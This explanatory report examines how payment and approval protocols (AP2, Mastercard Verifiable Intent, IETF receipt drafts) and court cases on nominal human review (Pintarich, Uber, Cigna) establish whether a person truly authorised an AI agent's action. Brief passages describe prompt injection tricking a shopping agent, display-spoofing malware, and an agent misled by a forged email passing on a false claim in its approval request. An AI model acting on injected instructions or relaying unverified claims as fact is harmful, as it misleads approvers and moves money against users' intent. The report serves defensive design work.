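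AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that developers cannot prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text gives a model new instructions, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. A malicious web page might trick Ana's agent into buying poor seats, but as long as the checks work, the agent cannot use this mandate for a $500 purchase or pay a different seller.

The protection against buying twice is weaker. The agent must not use an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed, and AP2 suggests that ordinary code should control the agent's key to enforce this. The payment companies may reject a second purchase, but AP2 does not require them to. If the code is faulty and they do not check, Ana could pay $186 twice, with each payment below her $200 limit. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, uses a stricter test,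 accepting several purchases under one open mandate only if the mandate allows repeats and the total stays within every cumulative limit.

### What Ana's signature shows

AP2 offers two ways to sign Ana's open mandates. In one, she signs with a credential from an outside issuer, such as her bank. In the other, the agent's provider signs with its own key, and everyone else trusts it to have obtained her consent. In the documentation's sample open mandates, the signing key is labelled "agent-provider-key-1".

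Suppose Ana later denies approving the purchase. If it was signed with her own credential, the seller can show that someone used her key. If it was signed with the provider's key, the seller can show only that the provider vouched for her consent, and the signature would look the same even if a fault had made the provider's app sign without showing her anything.

Even Ana's own signature does not show that the mandate matched what she wanted. She may have wanted two seats together near the stage, while the agent may have listed ticket types that include single seats at the back. AP2 leaves the agent to work out what the user wants, but it requires the trusted surface to show the mandate before anyone signs it, so Ana has a chance to notice a mismatch. *Beyond the Mandate* does not assume that the limits in a mandate match the user's intent either. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's list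 of failures includes an instruction that is valid, correctly authorised and correctly carried out, but still goes against what the person meant.

A mistake about units could have a similar effect. AP2 defines limits on a payment amount in cents, so $200 is 20000, but the example directly below the definition has a maximum of "100.50". A programmer who copied the example might treat the field as dollars. The software would then read Ana's limit as $20,000, and her signature would still be valid because the number had not changed.

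### What AP2 leaves out

AP2 version 0.2 describes delegation from one agent to another as conceptually possible but outside the current specification. Suppose Ana's agent hands the task to a specialist ticket agent. Her open mandates accept only signatures made with key K, which belongs to the first agent. If the first agent signs, the specialist's role does not appear in the mandates. If the first agent gives the specialist a copy of K, nobody can tell which of them signed.

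The finance manager's chain has the same problem, since it needs a link from the purchasing agent to the payment sub-agent. AP2 might also have missed the fraud. It specifies a payee by identifier, name and sometimes website, so a mandate to pay the usual supplier could still match after somebody changed the supplier's bank account.

AP2 explains how to check mandates in a dispute. The person checking recalculates the hashes, confirms that the limits hold, and matches each receipt to its mandate. If everything matches, the mandates can serve "as evidence as to what the user, and each role saw". But AP2 does not specify how to resolve the dispute, how long anyone must keep the mandates, or how to retrieve them. Payment law determines whether Ana has to pay for a purchase she did not authorise.

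Without a retention rule, the evidence of what an agent bought could be lost. The payment mandate contains only a hash of the checkout. If Ana complains after eight months and both the seller and her agent have deleted the checkout mandate, the payment companies can show that she authorised up to $200 and that her agent paid $186, but not what it bought.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard introduced a related system, developed with Google, in March 2026. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, described it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised when an agent acts for them. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) is the draft specification, at version 0.1. It builds the record from up to three signed layers:

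| Layer | Signed by | What it contains | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider, such as a bank | The user's identity and the key on their device | About a year |
| 2 | User's device | Limits for the agent, or the final details of a purchase | 24 hours to 30 days for limits; about 15 minutes for final details |
| 3 | Agent | The final purchase and payment | About 5 minutes |

Each layer contains the key that must sign the next one. For Ana's tickets, her bank would sign her phone's key, her phone would sign the $200 limit and the agent's key, and the agent would sign the $186 purchase. A card network could check all three signatures without trusting the company that made the agent. Layer 1 addresses the weakness of mandates signed by an agent's provider by requiring a signature from the user's own device.

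Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, presents the two systems as complementary. He says AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify it. The two overlap considerably, however, because AP2's mandates are already signed and verifiable. Google and Mastercard have contributed both systems to the alliance, whose working groups will develop AP2 further.

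According to Mastercard's specification, software can enforce the amount, the payee and the merchant, but descriptions such as product name, brand, colour and size are only for information. Fourez's announcement gives the example of asking an agent to buy "a specific item in the right size". If the agent bought the wrong size from the right shop at an acceptable price, the description alone would not stop the purchase. Restricting the purchase to exact product codes could catch the mistake if the shop uses a different code for each size.

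The specification also leaves out dispute resolution, key management and compliance with payment regulations. Fourez wrote that the audit trail would let people resolve disputes "quickly and fairly", but that will depend on rules somebody else has to write. The omission of key management also matters, because a thief who can unlock Ana's phone could sign with her key.

The chain in the specification runs from the credential provider to the user and then to an agent, so the specification does not describe how to add a payment sub-agent either. It has a simpler mode for people who are present when they buy. In Mastercard's example, "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99", the user's device signs the final purchase and the agent only passes it on. Nobody then has to work out whether a general limit covered the purchase, because the signature applies to those three balls at that price.

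## Recording a person's approval of one exact action

A shopper whose phone signs for three tennis balls at $5.99 has approved one exact purchase. Suppose the finance director had followed the 9:10 phone call with a text to the manager reading "fine, pay it". The text would be better evidence than the call because it gives a time and a phone number. But it doesn't identify the invoice, the amount or the account, so it could refer to any of the fourteen payments.

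An approval record is stored evidence that an identified approver accepted one exact action before it happened. The record for the $48,000 payment needs seven pieces of information, because each one settles a dispute that would otherwise depend on conflicting accounts.

| The record contains | Without it, the company could not settle |
|---|---|
| The exact action | Whether the director approved a payment into the supplier's old account or the new one |
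| The policy version | Whether the rules that morning required one approver or two |
| What the screen displayed | Whether the director saw the account number or only the supplier's name |
| The approver and their key | Whether the director approved the payment or a colleague clicked the button |
| The time of approval | Whether the director approved before the money left or signed afterwards to protect the manager |
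| The expiry time | Whether an approval from two days earlier still counted after somebody changed the account |
| Proof of single use | Whether the same approval also covered a second $48,000 payment the next day |

The approval record has to include the account number, because a record of "invoice 7731, $48,000" would match a payment into either account. If someone changes the account in the supplier's file after the approval, the payment no longer matches the record, so the approval doesn't cover it. This would not have stopped this fraud, if it was one, because somebody had changed the account the day before. The director would have approved the new number, perhaps without noticing that it was new.

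### Two drafts that are not yet standards

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a format that covers all seven, although evidence of what the screen displayed is optional. Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, the company behind the format. *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler record carried inside an OAuth token. Liu, Zhu and colleagues work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta.

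Both documents are internet drafts, working papers that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Neither is a standard, and no IETF working group has adopted either. Schrock's draft reached version 12 on 16 August 2026 and expires in February 2027. Liu and colleagues published their second version, numbered 01, on 22 June 2026, and it expires on 25 December unless they renew it. Many similar proposals exist, and the more mature ones all identify the action by its hash, as Schrock notes in *Authorization Evidence Chains* (2026).

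### From the proposed payment to the receipt

Suppose the company uses Schrock's format. At 9:16 the purchasing agent proposes the payment, and the pre-execution check holds it. The approval software writes the payment out as a short file called the action object and computes its hash. It then puts that hash into a second file, the authorisation context, along with the terms of the approval. In simplified form, the two files might look like this:

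```
ACTION OBJECT
    type:         pay invoice
    invoice:      7731
    amount:       48000.00 USD
    account:      4821
    proposed by:  purchasing-agent
    policy:       supplier payments, version 7
    requested:    09:16:02

AUTHORISATION CONTEXT, for the director to sign
    action hash:  9f2c...
    policy hash:  77ab...
    approver:     finance-director
    for use at:   payments.company.example
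    attempt:      Q0ND...
    display hash: 4a8e...
    valid:        09:16:05 to 09:31:05
```

Two programs could write the same payment with the fields in different orders, producing different hashes. The draft therefore prescribes a single way to write each file. It also requires software to reject a file that contains the same field twice. Otherwise, one program might read the first "amount", $480, and show it to the director, and another might read the second, $48,000, and pay it.

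If somebody edited the text of version 7 of the policy but kept the version number, the policy hash would change, so the director's approval would not count under the edited rules.

The director's phone displays the payment, and the director approves it with a fingerprint or PIN. The phone then signs the hash of the whole context. It also signs refusals, so the company can prove that the director said no.

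Before paying, the payment system checks the signature, the validity period and the policy, and confirms that the payment matches the approved action. It also checks that the approver is someone the current policy would have chosen, and that the agent has not approved its own proposal. The outcome is "satisfied", "refuse" or "indeterminate". "Indeterminate" means that the system could not reach something it needs, such as a list of cancelled keys. A "satisfied" outcome does not release the money, because Schrock treats the signed approval as evidence and leaves the decision to the company's own authorisation system.

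The "attempt" number matters when a payment needs two approvers. Suppose the director signs at 9:18 but the chief executive refuses. The agent asks again at 9:25, and this time the chief executive signs but the director refuses. Each has now signed once for the same invoice, and neither signature has expired. Someone could present the two signatures as a joint approval, but the payment system will reject them because their attempt numbers differ.

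Once the payment system has accepted the approval, the software assembles a receipt, whether or not the money arrives. The receipt contains the action, the signed contexts, a record that the approval has been used, and proof that the receipt is in a log. An auditor with the right public keys can check it years later without contacting the company.

How much a receipt proves about the payment depends on where the check happens. In the strongest arrangement, the payment system itself refuses to pay without a valid approval. A gateway in front of the payment system is weaker, because someone who controls its code can bypass it. In the weakest arrangement, the company only collects receipts for audit, and payments go ahead regardless. A missing receipt is good evidence of a bypass in the first two arrangements, but in the third it may mean only that nobody asked for approval.

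The design has had limited testing. Computer-checked models cover rules such as the ban on self-approval, but Schrock acknowledges that they leave out the list of approvers' keys and the log. An outside developer's program passed 164 test cases in July. The newer procedure for checking an approval before payment has only one implementation and 27 test cases, all from the project itself.

### Who holds the key

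Schrock distinguishes three ways of holding an approver's key. The recommended way keeps it in the approver's phone or security key, which signs only after a fingerprint or PIN. The second, storing the key in ordinary software, gives less assurance. In the third, the approval service logs the approver in and then signs on the approver's behalf. Recipients should treat that signature as the service's own statement, because the service could sign without the approver.

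A key in the director's phone prevents this kind of forgery, but somebody still has to record that the key belongs to the director. The draft stores this record in an approver directory. If the approval service alone controlled the directory, it could enter its own key under the director's name and use it to sign any approval. The company should therefore sign the directory, or have a second party, such as one of its administrators, confirm each new entry.

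A mistake in registering a device undermines every later approval from it. *PSEA Token Profile* (Yossif, 2026), another draft for signed approvals, describes an attacker who registers their own device under a victim's name. Every later approval from that device passes all the checks because the key, hardware and fingerprint are genuine, even though they belong to the attacker.

### Expiry, backdating and single use

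The approval in Schrock's own example lasts 15 minutes. With that limit, an approval given two days before the $48,000 payment would have expired long before the account changed. A short limit causes little trouble when the payment is ready to send, but it can be inconvenient when the approver is unavailable, such as during a flight.

The time written in a signed file is not good evidence of when someone signed it. Schrock added a warning about this in version 12. A thief who steals a key can sign an approval today and date it last month, and someone checking it offline cannot tell it from a real one. A director who first heard of the invoice that afternoon could likewise try to protect the manager by signing an approval dated 9:10. The auditor therefore needs independent evidence of the order of events, such as an outside timestamp or a log entry that somebody else had already accepted.

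To enforce single use, the draft gives each approval a state. An approval starts as requested, may become approved, and ends as committed, denied or expired. The last three states are final. When the payment system accepts an approval, it marks the approval as committed in the same step and will reject a second copy.

This works only among systems that share one up-to-date record of used approvals. If the company had two payment systems with separate records, each could accept the director's approval, and the company would send $96,000 on one signature. The receipt from either payment would look normal. Schrock says that checking a receipt offline cannot rule out a second use of the same approval.

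### When the server signs the evidence

In the design by Liu and colleagues, an agent asks an authorisation server for a token. The server shows the user a page with text such as "Add items under $50 to cart", and the user clicks "Allow" without signing anything. The server then signs a record of the text it displayed, how the user responded and when, and puts the record in the token.

| | Schrock | Liu and colleagues |
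|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The approver's device, in the recommended form | The authorisation server |
| How the record identifies the action | A hash of every detail | The text on the page |
| Who could forge an approval | Someone with the approver's key or control of the directory | Whoever controls the server |
| How often the approval works | Once, within one shared record | As often as the token allows |

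Liu and colleagues warn that a compromised or malicious server could fabricate a record of consent, because the server controls both the page and the signing key. Where this matters, they recommend adding a signature from the user or an independent audit. The server's record can still be useful if whoever runs the server has no stake in the dispute. If a supplier sues the company over the $48,000, a record signed by a bank's server is fairly persuasive, but one signed by the company's own server is mostly the company's own claim.

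The record has gaps even if the server is honest. The signature covers an identifier, the displayed text, the response and the time, but not the user's name, which is elsewhere in the token. A company that kept the record but discarded the token could prove only that the server recorded somebody clicking "Allow". The draft defines confirmation as an explicit action, but one of the suggested values for the response is "implicit_consent", so a server could apparently sign a record for a director who had clicked nothing.

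Liu and colleagues included some useful advice in the first version of the draft that the second omits. They recommended accepting evidence for financial transactions only within a short period, such as minutes, and keeping records long enough for disputes. They also pointed out that the signature covers the displayed text, so deleting that text to protect someone's privacy would invalidate the signature.

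### How far the system interpreted the request

People rarely give an agent every detail of what they want. *Agent Delegation Receipts* (Nelson, 2026) argues that instructions in ordinary language leave a gap between what users believe they authorised and what agents do. Liu and colleagues include an optional four-level label for the size of that gap. The last column of this table applies these levels to invoices.

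| Level | Example from the draft | Equivalent for invoices |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Transfer $100 to account X" | "Pay $48,000 for invoice 7731 into account 4821" |
| Low | "Add to cart": the system chooses a quantity of one and the saved address | "Pay invoice 7731": the system takes the amount and account from its files |
| Medium | "Buy cheap headphones": the system decides that cheap means up to $50 | "Pay the urgent invoices": the system decides that urgent means 30 days late |
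| High | "Plan my trip to Tokyo": the agent turns this into flights, a hotel and an itinerary | "Sort out our supplier problems": the agent plans payments, emails and new credit terms |

When a manager approves a high-level goal such as "clear the overdue invoices", the agent makes most of the choices. Suppose the manager would agree with each choice with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The probability that the manager would agree with all n choices is then 0.95ⁿ, which is about 49% for fourteen payments. The manager's signature on the goal is therefore weak evidence that they wanted all fourteen payments, even if the agent's judgement is good.

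Showing the user the result before asking for approval largely solves this problem. If the agent turns "plan my trip to Tokyo" into one flight and one hotel, and the user approves both at the stated prices, the vagueness of the original request hardly matters. An investigator should therefore read the level together with the displayed text, because a high level is most damaging when that text showed only the goal.

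A low level can also be misleading. Taking the account number from the supplier's file would have sent the $48,000 to a fraudster, even though it looks like a minor default, similar to using a saved delivery address.

The label is also easy to get wrong, because the draft defines the levels only by short descriptions and examples. "Clear the overdue invoices" might count as low, since due dates are facts, or as medium, since somebody has to decide whether "clear" covers an invoice whose bank details changed yesterday. A company in a dispute would prefer the lower label. The server's signature on the confirmation doesn't cover the level, so nothing protects the label once somebody separates the record from the signed token.

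### What the screen showed and what the phone signed

A person approves the words shown on a screen, but the device signs a hash, which may represent a different action. Yossif gives the example of malicious software that displays "Approve $10 transfer to Alice" when the payment is actually $10,000 to Mallory. The user approves with a real fingerprint, and the device signs the $10,000 payment. The bank checks the signature against the payment it is about to make, finds that they match, and pays Mallory.

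Yossif's format ties the signature to the payment but not to what the screen displayed. In this example, it would not prevent the theft, but it would leave good evidence of what the device signed.

Schrock calls this kind of deception the gravest risk in the receipts design and requires several defences. The approver's software must generate its display from the file it hashed, never from a separate description. For high-value payments, the company must specify the display's layout in the policy, so that the approver's signature covers it. Above a threshold the company chooses, the amount and the recipient must also appear on a second screen that the approval service does not control. For the $48,000 invoice, the bank could send the account number to the director's phone through its own app.

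Thallapelly (2026), in *OASNT*, goes further and makes the phone sign a hash of the text it displayed. Software generates that text from the action by a fixed rule, so the director would see something like this:

```
payment.transfer
amount: 48000.00
payee: acct_4821
```

The bank generates the same text from the payment it is about to make, hashes it, and compares the result with the phone's hash. If the phone's software had displayed "$480" and hashed that same text, the comparison would fail. This check is better than an instruction to display the right text, because nobody can check afterwards whether a program followed an instruction. Schrock credits Thallapelly with that observation, which prompted an optional procedure in the receipts draft for checking the display hash.

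A fully compromised phone could still sign the hash of the correct text while showing the director something else. Thallapelly's format includes the phone's report on whether its software is intact, but Thallapelly acknowledges that a compromised phone may falsely report that it is intact.

According to Yossif, the first version of WebAuthn, the web standard for logging in with a fingerprint or security key, had optional features for showing a transaction and signing it. No browser implemented them, and the second version removed them. Yossif concludes that no deployed authentication standard now proves that a person approved specific content.

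*Secure Payment Confirmation*, a specification from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), lets a user's security device sign a payment's amount, currency and merchant web address. W3C explains that the browser controls the window that displays the payment, so a dishonest shop cannot simply draw its own. StandICT.eu, a European project on technical standards, reports that Chrome already supports the specification and that it can help payment companies meet an EU requirement to link each authentication to a particular transaction. The specification is still unfinished, since W3C (2026) published another candidate draft in July, and it relies on a trustworthy browser. But Chrome's support shows that a large company will deploy this kind of signing when payment rules give it a reason to.

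A truthful display can also go out of date. Suppose the director approves "pay $48,000 to the supplier's account on file" and someone changes the account on file a minute later. The description still matches the payment, so every check passes. Including the account number prevents this, but other details can change too, such as an exchange rate or an account balance. Thallapelly therefore requires the paying system to recheck any fact that must be current, and recommends that an approval last no more than two minutes.

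These measures might not have alerted the director that the account had changed the day before, because "acct_4821" looks like any other account number. The company could add a line to the action, such as the date the account was last changed. Schrock's draft also lets the agent attach a short reason for asking, and one of its examples mentions a "new beneficiary". The approver's signature covers this reason, so the company could later prove that the file the director signed included the warning. But an agent misled by a forged email might write that the supplier had confirmed the new account by phone, so the software must label the reason as an unverified claim.

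### The limits of a valid receipt

In July 2026, version 6 of the receipts draft described a link between an action and a "named, accountable human approver". Schrock has since narrowed the claim. The August versions refer only to an enrolled key and leave the directory's operator to establish whose key it is. The receipt for the $48,000 payment would show that the key listed under the finance director's name signed it, but the receipt would look the same if the director's assistant knew the PIN and used it to sign.

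The approval record would also look the same if somebody had threatened the director. Yossif lists this among the unsolved problems, since a phone can check only whether a fingerprint or PIN is correct.

Schrock also states that a valid receipt does not establish that an action was legal or safe, or that it took place. The director might have approved a payment that breached sanctions, or one that the bank later rejected. A valid receipt also does not establish that the approver understood the action. The director could approve all fourteen invoices in twenty seconds without reading them, and every receipt would still be valid.

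## Telling a real human decision from a formal sign-off

Courts have already had to work out whether a person really made a decision, mostly in disputes about software much simpler than an AI agent. Three of these disputes concerned a tax letter, a closed account and a refused insurance claim. Each looked like somebody's decision, and the judges had to ask what that person had actually done.

### A tax letter that nobody read

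In November 2014, the Australian Taxation Office told Joseph Pintarich, who had filed four years of tax returns late, that he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest, and Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, handled the request.

Pintarich and Celantano spoke by phone in early December. Celantano's note of the call records that Pintarich would pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest, but Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February 2015, it would "all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing so he could take it to his bank.

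Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters. A computer generated the letter, which went out without Celantano reading it. The letter carried a Deputy Commissioner's name and was worded as an agreement to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, described as a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then told him that it was still considering the interest, and later refused to waive more than a small part of it.

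Three appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia heard the dispute in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). All three thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, still held that nobody had decided to waive the interest. In their view, a decision of this kind needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest.

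The evidence for this was unusually good. Celantano had written his notes before any dispute arose. In February 2015 he told the accountant that the review was still under way, and in April he sent a senior officer a memo recommending what to do about the request. He also believed he could not waive more than A$75,000. His formal authority actually had no limit, but someone who thinks they lack the power to grant a request is unlikely to have granted it. Pintarich did not challenge these findings on appeal. Without the notes, the memo and Celantano's testimony, the judges would have had only the letter and the data he typed, which would have looked the same if he had meant to waive everything.

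The third judge, Kerr, dissented. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct was part of the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano had the authority, was working on this very request and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. That official has made a decision, though a mistaken one, and the law has separate ways of correcting mistakes. Kerr warned that agencies could otherwise disown a decision by pointing to what an official had privately thought. He also thought that a test based on human thought was becoming outdated because government departments already used software to make decisions in bulk.

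The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, doubted that they would be rare, citing a list of 29 legal provisions that let computers make decisions for 11 Australian federal agencies. Those provisions avoid the problem by treating the computer's output as the agency's decision. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018.

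Kerr's approach seems fairer to the person who receives a letter, because that person sees only the letter and cannot know what the official was thinking. The majority's approach is a more accurate test of whether anyone consciously agreed to give up the money. But, awkwardly, it may leave an agency less bound by a letter its officer ignored than by one its officer read. Contract law or a rule against going back on one's word might have protected Pintarich, but he raised those arguments too late for the court to consider them.

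The judgment concerned a power under an Australian tax statute, so it does not govern a company's payments, but the same disagreement could arise over the $48,000 invoice. If the finance director clicked "approve" while meaning to open a different invoice, the majority's reasoning would suggest that the director made no decision, while Kerr's would suggest that the director made one by mistake and that the supplier could rely on it.

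### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

The tax office won by showing that its officer had not made a decision, whereas Uber sought to show that its staff had. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which stopped them from working through its app. The drivers wanted the data behind the closures, and European law would entitle them to more information if software alone had made the decisions.

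Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its software only signalled possible fraud, and that one or more members of a risk team in Krakow then investigated each case by hand. In April 2023, the court found that Uber had not shown these investigations to be much more than a symbolic act, according to WageIndicator's summary, *April 2023*. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) likewise reports that the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop".

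Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently.

The court's finding does not rule out that the staff in Krakow studied these cases carefully. Uber lost the point because it described a procedure without showing that people carried it out. It might have done better with dated case notes or a count of the fraud signals its staff had investigated and dismissed. Such records are easy to keep while a reviewer has the case open and very hard to produce afterwards.

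The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the data it had based the closures on. In October 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023), an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay the drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply. In a newer collective claim, WIE International alleges that Uber also breaks the rules on automated decisions when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates trips.

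### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The US health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It compares each claim with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepts each test or treatment. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors, for denial. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

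In March 2023, ProPublica reported on internal records showing that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the same speed. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said that 50 claims took about ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each.

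One of those patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he was deficient in vitamin D, calling the test "not medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then read the file and found that the test was justified, and Cigna paid.

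Cigna disputes most of this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions, it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. According to Cigna, they could work quickly because the policies already reflected current medical research, and they would reverse a denial on appeal if the patient supplied evidence that the test was necessary. In a statement quoted by Hilton (2025) in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna added that the review happens only after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using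 it to determine whether some services are medically necessary.

The argument about efficiency has some force, because comparing two codes with a list is a mechanical task, and a doctor who spent ten minutes on it would usually get the same answer. People at Cigna also made a real decision earlier, when they wrote the list. In 2014, for example, Cigna added a test for nerve damage after estimating in a company presentation that this would cause more than 17,800 extra denials a year, save about $2.4 million and "create a negative customer experience". That was a standing authorisation, and whoever approved it seems to have understood the consequences well.

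According to the plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a lawsuit filed in California in 2023, Cigna's policies stated that a medical director would determine whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because doctors signed the denials. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. The judge held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He also found that if doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as alleged, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

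That condition matters because at this stage a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' account is true and asks only whether it would amount to a breach of the law. The order did not establish how long Cigna's doctors spent or what they looked at.

The judge did look at evidence on one point, and there the records favoured Cigna. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that no such letters existed for three of the six plaintiffs. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but had no evidence of this. The judge therefore accepted that Cigna had not used PxDx to review those three plaintiffs' claims, and removed the three from the parts of the case about PxDx. This reasoning fits Zhao's rule that a missing entry is informative if the records are complete. Here the assurance that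 they were complete came from Cigna, which kept them, and the plaintiffs had nothing to test it against.

All six plaintiffs also lost their claim for unpaid benefits, because they had not identified the plan terms that covered the treatments. Two claims survived, one alleging that Cigna breached its duties as the administrator of the plans and the other that it broke California's unfair competition law.

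By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and the parties had questioned several of its witnesses, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to argue that the case should proceed as a class action, with Cigna's response due on 11 January 2027 and the plaintiffs' reply on 15 March. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

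### Time, files, authority and contact

The time a reviewer spends is the easiest of these signs to measure, and it is most useful for identifying approvals that were too fast for a real review. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read five words in 1.2 seconds. That is too short to read a patient's file, though it might be enough to compare two codes. A long time proves much less. A director could open the $48,000 invoice, go to lunch and approve it an hour later, and the log would show an hour of review. If a company requires at least 30 seconds for each approval, its staff will learn to wait that long before approving.

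A record of which documents the reviewer opened is less likely to mislead by accident, and an empty record can be decisive. Celantano never opened the letter. If the log shows that a director approved an invoice without opening the page with the supplier's bank details, the director can hardly have compared the new account with the old one on that system. A log showing that the director opened the page would not prove that the director noticed the change. The record's value also depends on whether the documents contained what the reviewer needed to see. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims sent to them lacked basic information such as the patient's gender, so even a careful doctor who opened everything would have been missing relevant facts.

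Competence matters because some decisions should be made by people with particular knowledge. California law, for instance, allows only a licensed professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Cigna's medical directors were doctors, but a doctor's training adds little if the doctor never applies it to the patient. Checking qualifications is therefore useful mainly for identifying people who could not have made a real decision. A clerk who cannot understand a contract cannot have made a considered decision about it, but a lawyer's ability to understand it doesn't show that the lawyer considered it.

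A reviewer's formal authority to refuse can differ from their authority in practice. Celantano could formally waive any amount, but he believed that he could not. In companies, a more common problem is probably that a reviewer may be allowed to reject a proposal but get into trouble for doing so. ProPublica reported that Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. A doctor who stopped to open files would have looked slow. An investigator should therefore ask both whether the rules allowed refusal and what happened to people who refused.

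Contact with the person affected is strong evidence of effort, because a conversation takes time and usually leaves traces with both people. It can also bring in facts the software did not have, which is why its absence counted against Uber. But Pintarich spoke to the officer who handled his request, and a court still found that the officer had made no decision on it. For the invoice, a call to the supplier about its new bank account would be better evidence of a real review than any amount of time spent on the approval page, provided the director used a number the company already had rather than one from the suspicious email.

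### What a low refusal rate means

Suppose the finance director has approved 99% of the agent's proposed payments. The director may be signing without looking, or the agent may make very few bad proposals. Let b be the share of proposals that are bad, c the share of those that the director catches, and f the share of good proposals that the director refuses by mistake. The refusal rate r is

r = bc + (1 − b)f

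Two very different directors can have the same rate:

| | Careful director | Careless director |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals (b) | 1% | 10% |
| Bad proposals caught (c) | 100% | 10% |
| Good proposals refused (f) | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal rate (r) | 1% | 1% |
| Bad payments per 1,000 proposals | 0 | 90 |

A high refusal rate is also ambiguous. A director who refused one payment in five at random would look independent but would catch only about a fifth of the bad ones.

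The company needs an independent estimate of b or c to tell the careful director from the careless one. It could have a second person examine a random sample of approved payments. It could also plant false invoices that ought to fail, and stop them before any money moves. Airports similarly add images of weapons to the X-ray pictures that security staff see. If a director approved all of 20 planted invoices, the company could be 95% confident that the director's true catch rate for such invoices was below about 14%. The test works only if the planted invoices resemble real fraud and the director cannot tell that they are tests.

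Appeals are a weaker substitute. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Even if every appeal succeeded, 95% of the denials would stand without anyone looking at them again. A naive error rate that counted only overturned denials would therefore be at most 5%.

All these measurements describe a reviewer's habits. They help a court decide whether a company's review process was real, as in the Uber case, but are less useful for judging a single approval. A director who catches 90% of planted invoices may still have approved the $48,000 payment while thinking about something else.

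### How people check a machine's suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine recommends, or to miss what it fails to flag, even when better evidence is available. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

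Students in a simulator have little at stake, so a test with professionals is more persuasive. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

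| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists were qualified, had the images in front of them and were free to disagree. Their work would have passed most of the usual tests of a real review, yet the suggestion still changed their answers. The experiment used a small group and a higher share of wrong suggestions than a good system would make, so the figures do not predict how often errors occur in a clinic.

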